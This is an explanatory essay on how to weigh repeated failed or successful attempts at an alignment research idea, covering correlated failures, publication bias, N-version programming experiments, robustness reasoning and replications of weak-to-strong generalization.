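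Under the beta-binomial model, enough failures will bring belief close to zero. This no longer holds if a single fault could make every attempt fail. For example, all the groups might use a benchmark that cannot detect the improvement they are looking for. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite-tracking case in which two supposedly separate checks imported the same constants, so no input could make them disagree about what a status code meant.

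Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of such a flaw, and that without it the attempts are independent with *p* = 0.5. If the idea is sound, the chance that all five fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.031 = 0.225, and belief in the idea falls to 0.18. More failures shrink only the second term, so belief approaches 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, but never falls below that.

Starting from even odds, with no successes, the four sets of assumptions lead to these beliefs:

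| Assumptions | 1 failure | 2 failures | 5 failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, *p* = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Independent, *p* = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Beta-binomial, average *p* = 0.5, correlation 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Shared flaw with probability 0.2, otherwise *p* = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much a shared flaw can matter. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked a team of statisticians to map the wreck's likely location. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team multiplied each possible location's probability by the chance that a search would have missed a wreck there. This is the same step as multiplying by 1 − *p*. Aircraft and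 ships had found no floating debris for almost six days, which seemed so unlikely that the team put a probability of 0.7 on the surface search having been ineffective for some unknown reason.

Ships had also listened for the acoustic beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and the sensors a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was 0.92 if they survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always did so together. Stone and colleagues used a weighted average of 0.77, so they multiplied a location's probability by 0.23 for each ship's path that came within range.

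Taken literally, that rule leaves a factor of 0.05 after two passes over the same spot, which is too low because dead beacons would have been silent on both. The team put the chance that both beacons were dead at 0.16, so the factor should have stayed at or above 0.16 however many passes the ships made. The wreck was later found in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and tests on a recovered beacon suggested that both had failed.

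The team had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed they had failed, and the wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have estimated the wreck's location and the beacons' failure jointly. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that this would also have given them a probability that the beacons had failed. In a similar joint estimate for the idea and the benchmark, five failures raise the probability that the benchmark is flawed from 20% to 33%. If the idea is sound, that probability is 89% after those failures.

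After five failures, a sixth attempt of the same kind has a 1% to 4% chance of success under all four sets of assumptions in the table, so the choice of model matters little to a group deciding whether to make one. The chance is highest for *p* = 0.1, where the idea is more likely to be sound but hard to implement. A sixth attempt that avoids the suspected flaw would be more useful. In the shared-flaw model, it has about a 9% chance of success, compared with 1% for an attempt that uses the same benchmark. If it also fails, belief in the idea drops from 0.18 to 0.10, which is lower than any number of further failures on the old benchmark could take it.

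### How many independent attempts are five correlated ones worth?

Survey statisticians often summarise correlation with an effective number of observations:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Five attempts with a correlation of 0.3 estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 2.3 independent attempts would. The 2.3 is 5 divided by the design effect, 2.2. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* defines the design effect as the ratio of the variance under clustered sampling to the variance under simple random sampling. At this correlation, the effective number of independent attempts cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many groups take part.

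The formula doesn't measure how strongly an unbroken run of failures counts against an idea. In the beta-binomial example, five failures count as much as about 2.7 independent ones, whereas the formula gives 2.3, and the gap grows with more attempts. The formula caps the effective number at 3.3, which would keep belief in the idea from falling below 0.09, but ten failures already lower it to 0.07.

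In the shared-flaw example, the formula errs in the opposite direction. The correlation between attempts is only 0.17, so the effective number can rise to 6. The average success rate, counting the cases with the flaw, is 0.4. Six independent failures at that rate would leave belief at 0.04, but belief can't actually go below 0.17. This is because the correlation describes pairs of attempts, while the chance that all of them fail depends on the whole distribution of *p*. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* notes that distributions with the same average and correlation can differ in their higher moments. The effective number is therefore a reasonable guide to how many groups to recruit, but it doesn't reliably measure what their failures show.

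### False successes

The calculations so far assume that an unsound idea never appears to succeed. Suppose instead that an attempt at one appears to succeed 5% of the time, and that attempts are again independent with *p* = 0.5. A success then multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and a failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Five failures leave belief at 0.04. One success and four failures leave it at 0.43, slightly below where it started. Two successes and three failures leave it at 0.94.

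It also matters whether someone who hears of a success knows about the other attempts. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a formula for the case in which at least one of several teams reports a positive finding. With the inputs above, a reader who knows only that at least one of five attempts succeeded should give the idea a probability of 0.81 of being right. A reader who knows that exactly one succeeded should give it 0.43, and one who thinks there was only one attempt will give it 0.91.

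Ioannidis's own example is a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, in which each candidate starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A significant result from a single study raises this to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run similar studies and one of them gets a significant result, he puts it at only 1.5 in 10,000. (His formula seems to give about 2.5, which doesn't change the point.)

A second success restores most of the confidence. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) consider a claim that starts at odds of one to ten. They calculate that three or more significant results out of ten studies raise its probability to 90% if each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and to 74% if that chance is only 20%. They assume that the studies are independent and that nobody reports selectively.

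After one success in five, a group that can make one more attempt could try a sixth implementation or repeat the one that worked. A success with a new implementation would raise belief that the idea is sound from 0.43 to 0.88, and a failure would lower it to 0.29. If the successful implementation would work again 90% of the time when the idea is sound but only 5% of the time when it isn't, repeating it successfully would raise belief to 0.93, and failing to repeat it would lower belief to 0.07. With these numbers, the repetition is more informative, mainly because it would rarely fail if the idea were sound.

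The 5% figure assumes that the first success was a fluke. If test questions had leaked into the training data, the same code would succeed again for the same reason, so whoever repeats the work should at least use fresh data. Separate implementations that share a faulty measure have the same problem. If one false success made a second one 50% likely, the second would be as likely for an unsound idea as for a sound one, so it would be no further evidence that the idea is sound.

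Five per cent is also probably too low when groups can adjust many settings. Ioannidis models this as the share of analyses that should have been negative but end up positive. If that share is 10%, an unsound idea appears to succeed 14.5% of the time, and two successes in five attempts leave belief in the idea at 0.68 instead of 0.94.

### Attempts that nobody reports

These calculations need a full count of attempts, and readers rarely have one. *Reporting all results efficiently* (Laitin, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a US programme of social-science experiments, which found that researchers had published nearly two-thirds of the studies in which all or most hypotheses were statistically significant, but fewer than a quarter of the null findings. Researchers report a bit more sharing when they describe their own behaviour. In *Current practices in sharing null results*,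 part of a 2025 white paper from the publisher Springer Nature, 68% of the researchers who had obtained null results said that they had shared some. But this included emails and conversations, and only 30% had submitted a paper based on them to a journal. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but gives no rate.

Missing failures make an idea look better than it is. If one group succeeds, four fail, and only a quarter of the failures appear, readers see one success and one failure. Successes can go missing as well. Laitin and colleagues suggest that a replication that confirms an earlier finding may not be newsworthy enough to publish, while one that overturns it is. An AI company might also keep a method that works to itself. With the same inputs as before (*p* = 0.5, and false successes 5% of the time), readers who take the published record to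 be complete would be misled as follows:

| What happened | What readers see | Belief from the full record | Belief from what readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 4 failures | 1 success, 1 failure | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 1 success, 3 failures | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 3 failures | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The published record can be far off in either direction, so it isn't safe to treat it as a cautious estimate. If enough groups try an unsound idea, at least one will probably get a false success. With twenty independent groups and a 5% false-success rate, the chance of at least one false success is 64%, and that may be the only result anyone publishes.

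Readers can partly correct for this if they know how many groups tried. If groups publish two-thirds of successes and a quarter of failures, an unreported attempt is more likely to have failed, and it multiplies the odds by 0.74, compared with 0.53 for a published failure. In the first row of the table, a reader who knows about the three groups that didn't report would move from 0.84 to 0.68. That is still well above 0.43, because the reader can't be sure that all three failed.

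Public registries show how many attempts were registered, even when the results are missing. Laitin and colleagues looked at 3,845 projects in an economics registry that had passed their planned end date, and only 421 had reported results there. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a similar registry for AI safety, along with a venue that deliberately accepts negative results. Until such a registry exists, most readers will have to guess how many attempts they haven't heard about.

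### Where *p* and the correlation could come from

Attempts at a single idea aren't enough to estimate *p* or the correlation. Five failures could mean that the idea is unsound, that it is sound but *p* is low, or that it is sound but the tests share a flaw. Estimating *p* requires looking at other ideas already known to work and counting how many of the groups that tried them succeeded. Estimating the correlation requires several attempts at each of many such ideas.

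The nearest measurements come from ordinary programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification for a missile-launch decision. Forty-eight of them, or 70%, passed a screen of 200 tests. The rate varied from 53% to 100% between agent systems, so *p* depends on the implementer as well as the task. The agents had a detailed specification and fifteen worked examples. An alignment idea usually comes with much less, so 0.7 is probably too high an estimate of *p*.

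Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Among the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 had a correlation of 1, meaning they failed on exactly the same inputs, and 56 had a correlation of zero or less. An average correlation would describe very few of these pairs. This pattern looks more like a shared flaw in some groups of programs than like the smooth spread of the beta-binomial model. But correlations between research groups across ideas could look quite different from these correlations between programs across inputs.

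Repeated attempts by AI agents might eventually give better estimates for alignment. The AI company Anthropic has studied agents that search for ways to mitigate ten alignment failures. Anyone who kept the results of every run, including the unsuccessful ones, could calculate a success rate for each problem. That rate would apply only to agents of that kind, which are also likely to make similar mistakes.

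Publication bias hides failures, so success rates in the published literature are usually too high, and using them as *p* makes each published failure look like stronger evidence against an idea than it is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on machine-learning methods for solving equations in fluid dynamics. Of these articles, 93% reported outperforming traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. With *p* set to 0.93, a single failure would lower belief from 0.5 to 0.07, whereas with a *p* of 0.5 it would lower belief only to 0.33.

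Asking a language model for an estimate may not avoid the problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a literature with too few failed experiments becomes training data with the same gap. Lee proposes to test whether language models overestimate the success of clinical trials, but has not yet done so. Asking researchers to write down their own *p* before the attempts start takes little effort and at least prevents them from revising it afterwards, although their guesses may be no better.

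Because these inputs are so uncertain, it makes more sense to calculate a range than a single belief. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the chance of a shared flaw anywhere from 0 to 0.3, belief in the idea after five failures is between 0.002 and 0.29. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the flaw. When the chance of a flaw is 0.3, raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 only lowers belief from 0.29 to 0.23. A group that suspects a shared flaw will therefore learn more by checking for it than by refining its estimate of *p*.

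## When do implementations count as independent?

Groups that work in different places and never speak to each other can still fail for the same reason. Software engineers ran into this in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs safer through N-version programming. In this method, several teams each write their own version of a program, and the computer runs every version and acts on the majority's answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions rarely going wrong on the same input.

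### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that hope with 27 students at two American universities. From the same specification, each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 240 intermediate results along the way. The students were told not to discuss the project. To be accepted, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

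Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Voting still helped, since groups of three had an average failure rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001.

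About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. But the same mistake did not always cause failures on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. This caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

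Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different errors that led to failures on the same inputs, because some special cases caused difficulties in several parts of the program. Alignment attempts could also fail together this way. Suppose one group's code cuts off long documents and another group's model loses track of them. Both attempts will fail on a benchmark of long documents, but reading the code won't reveal a common bug. The groups could discover the problem by comparing which test questions each got wrong.

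Differences in location and experience did little to prevent common faults. In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student at the other university who had no professional experience.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In their own study of six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

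In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that voting compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail together, and they found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested this. They add that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, leaving the programs little room to differ. They also cite *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs written using a method close to UCLA's. It too found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

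Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame their findings on their students or methods. The result doesn't settle whether N-version programming is worth the cost, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish independence and the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

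If an alignment claim is vague, groups end up testing different things, as some of the many-analysts studies found. But if the instructions also prescribe the method, every group inherits any flaw in it. Knight and Leveson's specification described what the program had to do but not how to do it. Groups testing an alignment idea could likewise agree on a precise claim and leave the design open.

### The same experiment with language models

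In 2026, Ron and colleagues gave AI coding agents the specification that Knight and Leveson's students had worked from. The agents' programs also failed together more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to two similar conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through the points is too large when they form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Several agent systems made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Voting among groups of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

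One specification might be unusual, so results from many tasks are useful. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to how often programs failed together.

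The calculation treats all tests of a given type as equally difficult, so part of the excess probably arises because some tests are harder than others. But hard tests are one reason separately written programs fail together, so this affects the explanation more than the practical conclusion. Using a new prompt with the same model barely counts as a separate attempt, and even a new model removes only some of the overlap.

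### Independence or the right difference?

Full independence is therefore rare, and some philosophers of science think it is the wrong thing to look for. They call a result robust if different methods agree on it. The population biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that biologists should study the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

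The philosopher William Wimsatt supported this with the same multiplication that applies to independent failures. If five methods each mislead us 20% of the time, independently, the probability that all five do so at once is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that models built to Levins's recipe cannot be independent, because the recipe requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption is false, the models may all agree on a false result. According to *Robustness Analysis* (2006), which defends the practice, Orzack and Sober also complained that agreement between models confirms a claim without any new observation. This second complaint does not apply to alignment attempts, which produce observations, but the first does.

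In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach answers that agreement can be good evidence without independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Brown first saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the unusual shape of the grains was responsible. He ruled that out when he saw the motion in other pollen. He then saw it in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experiments varied the fluid, the container and the lighting. Physicists eventually concluded that the motion came from within the fluid.

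These experiments, one with pollen in water and the other with powdered stone, were far from independent. They shared the water, the microscope and the lighting, so if one was misleading, the other probably was too. The second still added something, because if a vital force had been the cause, the stone dust should have stayed still. For Schupbach, a new test adds support when we would expect the same result again under the favoured hypothesis but a different one under a rival that has survived so far, however much or little the tests differ in other respects.

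Schupbach intends this to cover theoretical models as well as experiments, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines its limits for theoretical models. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) argues that agreement between idealised models can count as support when their idealisations together cover the space of possibilities in the right way. Covering the possibilities also helps in experiments. If a method fails with small, medium and large AI models, it is hard to blame the failure on model size.

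One weakness of Schupbach's criterion is that researchers can only apply it to rival explanations they have thought of. In the 1980s, for example, no one chose programmers by whether they would remember the 180-degree case. A test that differs from earlier ones in many ways may rule out a rival that nobody has noticed, so broad variety is still useful after researchers have addressed the rivals they know about.

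### Applying the criterion to a failed method

For a negative result, such as a student in weak-to-strong training doing no better than its teacher, the favoured hypothesis is that the idea is wrong, and the rivals are the other possible reasons for the failure. A second failure rules out a rival only if that rival would have led us to expect the second attempt to succeed.

| Why the first attempt may have failed | Change that removes this explanation if the method fails again |
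|---|---|
| The training code had a bug | Rewrite the code, or use code that has reproduced a known success |
| The learning rate or another setting was wrong | Search a wider range of settings |
| The student was too small to outperform its teacher | Use a larger student |
| The teacher was already almost as good as the student could become | Choose a task that leaves more room for improvement |
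| The teacher's mistakes followed a pattern that is easy to copy | Use a teacher that makes different mistakes |
| The answer key contained the teacher's mistakes, so it marked improvements as wrong | Have people check the answers |

Suppose a second group writes its own code but uses the same settings, student, task, teacher and answer key. Its work rules out only one of these six explanations, even if the two groups have never met. The first group could rule out a different one itself by training a larger student.

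Changing one thing at a time can mislead when an attempt fails for two reasons. Suppose the code has a bug and the student is too small. One group fixes the bug and another uses a larger student, but both fail because each leaves the other problem in place. Readers might conclude that neither was the problem. If a single group changes both and still fails, it rules out both explanations and their combination. If it succeeds, it can undo the changes one at a time to find out which mattered.

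A larger student, like any new design, needs its own positive control, such as showing that it can learn the task from true labels. If its training is unstable, we can't use its failure to judge whether the first student was too small.

### An overlap table

Listing what several attempts share helps show how many rival explanations they have ruled out. The rows below are the parts most likely to matter in alignment research. A base model is the trained model that a group starts from, and a baseline is a simpler method that a new one must beat to be worth using.

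| Shared part | How it can make failures coincide | Why groups may want to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The same people make the same assumptions and read the claim in the same way | Skill stays constant while something else changes |
| Code | Every attempt inherits the same bug or default setting | Differences in results cannot come from the code |
| Base models | Every attempt starts from a model that lacks an ability the method needs | Groups can compare methods without also comparing models |
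| Training data | The same errors or narrow range of tasks hide the benefit | Groups save money and can compare methods directly |
| Baselines | An unusually well-tuned baseline makes every version look useless | Every version has to pass the same bar |
| Measure of success | No attempt can register the improvement that occurred | Effect sizes are comparable |
| Tuning effort | Every group stops after a few trial runs and misses the settings that work | The method and its baseline get an equal chance |

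Several of these parts can also produce false successes. If every group compares the method with the same weak baseline, they may all report a gain that would disappear against a stronger baseline.

The rows are often related, which makes it hard to say which shared part matters most. In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes defend their finding that in studies of software that predicts programming faults, results depended more on which research group ran the study than on which algorithm it tested. Their critics had argued that the effect was weaker, because particular groups tended to use particular datasets. Shepperd and colleagues reply that the critics reanalysed only a small part of the data. But in alignment research too, particular authors will often use particular data, so it is worth recording authors and data separately even when they seem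 to give the same information.

Some sharing is indirect. Two groups may write their own training code on top of the same software library, or use base models from different companies that learned from much of the same text. Most groups will also have read the paper that first proposed the idea. If that paper recommends a prompt or dataset, many groups will use it, and a poor recommendation will affect all of those groups. When a paper doesn't give the source of a component, marking the entry as unknown is better than assuming the component was new.

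A shared measure is the hardest case, because readers need one to compare results but it can make every attempt fail. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, since in an earlier experiment tiny rounding differences had made correct programs look wrong. In the AI-written programs, Ron and colleagues found two ways of testing an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave different answers with this function, so programs that used one of them counted as failing. A reasonable compromise is for every group to report one common measure and at least one of its own choosing. If the method fails on the common measure but helps on several of the others, the common measure is the first thing to check.

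### Five papers, two lines of evidence

In an invented example, five papers test whether people find more of an AI model's mistakes if the model marks the doubtful steps in its own answers. All five report negative results.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Group A | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
| Code | A's | A's | A's | C's | C's |
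| Base model | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
| Training data | Maths | Law | Maths | Medicine | Medicine |
| Baseline | Unmarked answers | Unmarked answers | Unmarked answers | Random marks | Random marks |
| Measure | Mistakes found | Mistakes found | Mistakes found | Time per mistake | Time per mistake |
| Tuning effort | 3 trial runs | 3 trial runs | A's settings | 40 trial runs | C's trained model |

The five papers come from four groups and use three base models and three kinds of data, but they provide only two separate lines of evidence, one from Papers 1 to 3 and the other from Papers 4 and 5. The first three papers all use Group A's code. Suppose that by default this code cuts off every answer after 300 words, before the model has marked most of the doubtful steps. The method would then fail in all three papers even if the idea is right, and using legal data in Paper 2 and a new model in Paper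 3 would not prevent this. Paper 5 recruits new reviewers but shows them answers from the model that Group C trained for Paper 4, so both papers fail if that training went wrong.

The extra papers in each line still add a little evidence. Suppose each line has a 40% chance of a flaw that makes all its papers fail, and that without such a flaw a sound idea succeeds in five papers out of six. A sound idea then has an even chance of succeeding in any single paper. If belief in the idea starts at 0.5, the five failures lower it to 0.14. Five independent failures would lower it to 0.03, and two would lower it to 0.20, so the five papers provide only slightly more evidence than two independent ones.

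How many implementations count as independent depends on which rival explanation is being considered. The five papers use three base models, so they provide three separate tests of whether the base model was too weak. If all five had used the same measure, they would provide only one test of whether that measure could detect the benefit.

Before anyone writes a sixth paper, someone should run an inexpensive control on Group A's code by giving it long answers with known doubtful steps and checking whether the model gets to mark them. If it does, the first three papers become stronger evidence against the idea, and if it doesn't, they no longer count against it.

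## What did repeated implementations of weak-to-strong training show?

Developers usually steer AI models by having people rate the models' answers, then training the models towards the answers people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, the ratings will often be wrong, and a model trained on them might learn the raters' mistakes. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) ran an analogous experiment at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model stood in for the human raters and a much larger model stood in for the future model.

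Other groups have since built their own versions of weak-to-strong training. The evidence from these differs a lot across three easily confused claims: that the student outperforms its teacher, that particular changes to the training increase its lead, and that people could supervise superhuman models in this way.

### From weak labels to a PGR

For language tasks, the OpenAI group proceeded as follows:

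1. They split a dataset with known answers in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on the first half.
2. The teacher labelled the second half. Its labels were probabilities, such as 0.7 that an answer is correct, and some of them favoured the wrong side.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.
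5. They scored all three models on new questions.

From these three scores, the group calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR). In one of its smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels scored 60.7%, and the same model trained on true labels scored 63.7%. The PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or about 0.58. A more capable student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, so its PGR is 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. It gained more accuracy from the same teacher but has a lower PGR, because true labels would have helped it more. Groups that use different students therefore can't tell from PGR alone whose method gained more accuracy.

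It isn't obvious that the student should beat its teacher. With unlimited data, a student that fits the teacher's labels perfectly would also copy the mistakes and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model already represents the task well after pretraining, so the labels only have to bring out an existing ability. The teacher's mistakes might then be harder to learn than the task.

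### Where the original methods worked

The group used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of about ten million. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, where the model finds the best move, and on reward modelling, where it predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. Students beat their teachers in virtually every setting, but the margins varied widely.

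| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Best modification |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when teacher and student are close in size | Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size: clear gains, especially for large students |
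| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on conversations without ratings: about 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

No modification helped in every setting. In bootstrapping, the teacher trains a slightly larger model, which then trains a still larger one. This helped in chess, barely helped on the language datasets, and did not help in reward modelling. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less of it in chess.

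The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student towards a mix of the teacher's label and the student's own rounded prediction. If the teacher gives an answer a 0.3 chance of being correct and the student gives it 0.8, the method rounds the student's 0.8 up to 1. With equal weights, the student then trains towards 0.65 instead of 0.3, so it can go on disagreeing with the teacher. According to OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. For smaller students, however, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

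The group chose its methods by checking them against true labels, so it might have picked ones that suited its test questions. To guard against this, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of the development work. It also tried about ten other changes, including stronger regularisation, averaging the model's weights and rephrasing the inputs, but most brought no improvement. The group says it did not tune these methods fully, so these results are better counted as inconclusive than negative.

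### A second implementation with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher for Llama 3 8B, a student with sixteen times as many parameters. It tested them on 25 datasets: the 22 original language datasets, an extra version of one of them, and two new ones. On four of these, all the models scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. Such high scores are surprising for a teacher with half a billion parameters, but a cue in the data that gives away the answer would explain them. The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 remaining datasets.

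EleutherAI's default training included the confidence loss, so this result does not strictly test plain fine-tuning. But the loss made so little difference in EleutherAI's comparison that plain fine-tuning would probably have produced a similar pattern.

The group then tried to increase the student's lead with strong-to-strong training. The student relabels its own training data, then a fresh copy of the large model learns from the new labels. Even if the copy imitates these labels perfectly, it should do no worse than the first student, and it might pick up fewer of the original teacher's mistakes. Two rounds produced no consistent improvement.

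Other experiments used probes, simple classifiers trained on the large model's internal activations. EleutherAI tried using the probes' predictions directly, removing the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the teacher, and training the student on the probe's labels. These methods sometimes performed best on individual datasets but did poorly overall. EleutherAI varied the probes' settings and the layer they read from without finding a clearly better combination, so poor tuning is less likely to explain these results than those of a method tried only once.

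EleutherAI also compared three altered losses with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. One penalised uncertain predictions, and another used only examples where the student's predictions were uncertain. Only the confidence loss looked promising. It beat cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not significant at the 5% level. A paired *t*-test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave 0.079.

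Winning on 16 of 21 datasets looks like stronger evidence than EleutherAI's two tests provide because a count of wins ignores the size of each gain or drop. If the loss function made no difference, each dataset would be a coin toss, and the probability of sixteen or more wins would be only 0.013. But sixteen gains of one point and five drops of three points would leave an average gain of only 0.05 points. Both tests take size into account, and their weaker results suggest that some of the five drops were large compared with the typical gain.

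The *t*-test also leaves a wide range of effects possible. With 21 datasets, a p-value of 0.135 puts the average gain about 1.1 standard errors above zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decline about 0.8 times as large as the observed gain to a gain about 2.8 times as large, so the loss function may be useless on a typical dataset or much more helpful than it seemed. EleutherAI therefore describes the evidence as weak and does not conclude that the loss function fails.

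Even a precise null result would have been weak evidence against the original finding. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the OpenAI group's chart, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, its student used about 250 times as much compute as its teacher, whereas the confidence loss had its largest effect when the student used several million times as much. The loss also made little difference in the original experiments in the part of the chart that matches EleutherAI's models. EleutherAI therefore warns that its negative results may not apply to larger models.

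EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why so many modifications failed, but the modifications may also have been poorly chosen. Evidence against the first explanation would be a method that, without access to true labels, recovers clearly more of the gap than plain training does with the same two models.

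### Better than the teacher or better than before?

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reached a much less favourable view of plain fine-tuning. They first circulated the analysis in 2024. In their mathematical model, the student already contains a mixture of concepts, such as different styles of answering, and the teacher's labels are meant to point out the right one. If the teacher's mistakes are systematic, the student's expected squared error is at least

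(1/(1 + η))² × (teacher's squared bias) + (η/(1 + η))² × (original model's squared bias),

plus a term that is never negative. Here η measures how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. At η = 0, the student inherits the teacher's whole bias. At η = 1, it keeps at least a quarter of the teacher's squared bias and a quarter of its own. No setting removes both. If the teacher's mistakes are random, plain fine-tuning can be right on average, but it needs more data than true labels would.

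In one set of experiments, small models such as Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B taught GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini to answer like a pirate, solve mathematical word problems or explain science by analogy. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in good pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The larger models picked up the style when fine-tuned on such answers, but their own answers became less accurate than before. Plain fine-tuning also did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics with any of the three teachers used for that task, and often made it worse.

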